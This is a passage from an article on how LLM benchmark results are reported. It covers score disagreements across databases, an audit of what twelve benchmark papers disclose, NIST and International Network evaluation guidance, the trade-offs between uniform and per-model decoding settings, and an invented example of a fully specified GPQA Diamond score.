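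That example also shows how a database can create a disagreement. For "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% and the evaluator Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two scores may belong to models of different sizes. Reuel and colleagues checked by hand how well their software matches different spellings of the same name. Its matches were correct for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. A wrong match can merge two benchmarks and produce a false disagreement, or split one benchmark and hide a real disagreement.

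The five-point threshold also does not account for chance. In the reruns by Hochlehnert and colleagues, single runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Two runs with identical settings would differ by more than five points over half the time. On the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, a three-point difference is too large to be due to chance, but the threshold would not flag it.

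### Twelve papers read by hand

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After spending an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which score to cite. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they looked for the missing information in the original papers.

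They then examined the papers and code repositories of eight agent benchmarks and four static ones (HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP). One rater scored each benchmark 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields and averaged the scores.

| Field | What full marks require | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and exact software environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
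| Inference settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent benchmarks have a lower average than the static benchmarks because of the three fields other than decoding settings and harness. The agent benchmarks did slightly better on decoding settings. The harness field, which doesn't apply to the static benchmarks, raises the agent average from 0.36 to 0.38, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own numbers don't support their claim that it partly explains the gap.

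No agent benchmark got full marks for its harness, because none gave a digest of its software environment. A digest is a fingerprint calculated from the environment's contents, so it changes whenever they change. Several gave a tag instead, a name that the developers can later attach to different contents.

The individual scores are less reliable than the averages. A paper that names its sampling method and number of attempts should get full marks for inference settings, as AgentBench did. The SWE-bench paper names both (greedy decoding and one attempt per task) but got only 0.5. So did the HumanEval and GSM8K papers, which state the number of solutions sampled and the sampling method. Correcting these three scores would change the averages to 0.39 and 0.72, so the gap between the groups would remain.

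The web versions of the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers failed to load, so the rater used only their abstracts and code repositories. Some details marked as missing in this audit may therefore be in the full papers.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They conclude that harnesses should record the settings automatically, and that this would help more than stricter peer review. They extended two agent programs with about 30 lines of code to save a record after each run, and wrote a program that checks the record for missing fields. The program checks only the record's form, so it would accept a temperature of 999.

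None of the three audits was based on a full reading of a sample of recent model reports. Two raters reading complete reports and system cards could better measure what developers disclose about new models.

### What the standards cover

The NeurIPS checklist covers the least about decoding. It has no item for temperature or the number of attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues fill part of this gap by recommending at least ten runs on small benchmarks. The checklist does ask about error bars, but authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. The guidelines tell authors to state which source of variation the error bars cover. Authors can satisfy this with error bars over several training runs and still leave out the error from the choice of questions.

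EvalCards, which Dhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a form for documenting individual evaluations. It is separate from the similarly named *Evaluation Cards*. Reuel and colleagues object that people have to fill in such forms by hand, repeating work they have already done for other documents. Their own system and Every Eval Ever extract as much as possible from existing files, which makes it easier to collect many records but leaves many of them with empty fields.

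Government bodies have started to write guidance too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate models. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document their settings, separate the variation due to the attempts from the variation due to the questions, and consider publishing results for each question as well as averages.

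The Princeton researchers object that the draft presents repeated attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want several runs to be a basic requirement and use five per task themselves. Suppose one agent has a 70% chance of success on every task, while another always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 70%, but pass^5 is 17% for the first agent and 70% for the second. Their scores on a single run don't reveal this difference, and a developer could fix the second agent's failures far more easily.

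NIST's statistical guide by Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, covers error bars. It uses regression models that account for differences in difficulty between questions. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, this approach often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods.

The most detailed official guide is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 for independent evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide still cites NIST AI 800-2 as a draft.

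The guide also mentions the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test measures what it is meant to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat the evaluation). Nobody can repeat an evaluation without knowing its settings, but a company could meet the reproducibility requirement by giving the settings to a regulator and not to the public.

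The table compares the International Network's guide with the three record formats from 2026. For Reuel and colleagues, it shows only the minimum they consider necessary to rerun an ordinary benchmark.

| Item | International Network | Reuel and colleagues, minimum | Batzner and colleagues | Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Document and justify | Required | Optional field | Included |
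| Output limit | Not named | Required | Optional field | Included |
| Reasoning effort | Report with the score | No | Optional field | No |
| Attempts per question | Document | No | Optional field | Included |
| How attempts are combined | Document | No | Part of the metric | In the text, not in the template |
| Scorer | Same for all models | No | Part of the metric | Version of the grader |
| Provider or software | Document | No | Optional field | Included |
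| Date of the run | Not named | No | Optional field | Included |
| Uncertainty | Report | No | Optional field | No |
| Result for each question | Keep the logs | No | Optional file | No |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template has a field for the number of attempts but none for how to combine their results. If an evaluator enters 64 attempts and calls the metric "accuracy", readers can't tell whether the score is pass@1 averaged over the attempts or the accuracy of a majority vote.

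The optional fields of Every Eval Ever cover the most items. Batzner and colleagues required few fields so that the database could include older results with missing information. A stricter format would leave fewer fields empty, but the database would contain far fewer results.

### One setting for every model or the best for each

Evaluators who report all their settings still have to choose which settings to use. They can run every model at the same temperature or look for the temperature at which each model does best. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature for each model. NIST's draft includes both comparability and performance optimization among its design principles.

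The main argument for using a single setting is that nobody can favour a model by tuning it more carefully than the others. It also costs less, and readers can see at once what the evaluator did. But the same setting can suit one model better than another. For example, greedy decoding can cause reasoning models to get stuck in repetition loops. If a model's temperature is fixed, the evaluator may also be unable to use the same setting for every model.

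Using separate settings for each model shows more of what each can do. The International Network points out that a poor result with one prompt is weak evidence of what a model could do with a better one. But evaluators may tune the settings on the same questions they use for the final score, which the network's guide calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, the guide recommends using two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

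This split leaves few questions for the final score on small benchmarks. GPQA Diamond would have about 40 to 59, which would raise the standard error for a model that scores 80% from 2.8 points to between 5.2 and 6.3. AIME would have six to nine problems. The guide says that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. For AIME, an evaluator could instead tune the settings on one year's exam and use another year's for the score.

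A compromise is to run each model with the settings its developer recommends. The evaluator then doesn't tune anything, and no model runs at a temperature its developer advises against. This is a sensible default for comparing reasoning models, although a developer may have chosen the temperature because it gave a high score on the same benchmark.

The International Network's guide says that generation settings should depend on the purpose of the evaluation, but that scoring should always be the same for every model. Uniform scoring is sound but not sufficient, so the guide also tells evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, used one scorer for every model and still scored DeepSeek models much too low.

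If the budget allows, the evaluator can run the models under both a common setting and their recommended settings. If one model leads under both, that is stronger evidence that it is better. If the ranking changes, the report should give both results.

### A fully specified score

Here is an invented result with the information that readers need to compare it with others:

> **Model A (version of 3 November 2026) scored 80.3% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.3 points.** The score is pass@1, averaged over 16 sampled attempts at each of the 198 questions. The model ran on the developer's own service on 2 December 2026, with the developer's recommended temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, high reasoning effort, a limit of 32,768 output tokens and no tools. The prompt shows the four options, and a search pattern extracts the letter from the response. Responses without a letter (9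 of 3,168) count as wrong. The linked file contains the prompt, the harness version and the number of correct attempts at each question.

The standard error follows from the variance formula of Zhang and colleagues. If the success probabilities have a variance of 0.10 between questions, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{198}+\frac{0.803 \times 0.197-0.10}{198 \times 16}} = 0.023$$

Counting all 3,168 attempts as independent would wrongly give 0.7 points.

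Each item protects a particular comparison:

| Item | Comparison it protects |
|---|---|
| Model version, service and date | With a later score under the same model name, after an update or from a provider that cuts answers short |
| All 198 questions | With a score on a subset, such as 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified |
| Prompt with four options | With a score for free answers, which is usually lower |
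| Letter extraction and the nine missing letters | With a score from another scorer; accepting all nine responses would add 0.3 points |
| Pass@1 over 16 attempts | With a majority vote or pass@16 |
| Temperature and top-p | With a greedy score or a score at another temperature |
| Reasoning effort and output limit | With a model that had more or less room to reason |
| No tools | With a model that could run code or search the web |
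| Harness version | With a rerun by someone else |
| Standard error | With a model that scores a few points higher or lower |
| Correct attempts at each question | With another model on the same questions, through a paired comparison |

If the linked file also included the answers themselves, readers could apply a different scorer.

Most of these details are the same for every model in a results table, so a developer can state them once in the caption and mark only the exceptions, such as a rival's score copied from another report or a model run at a different temperature.
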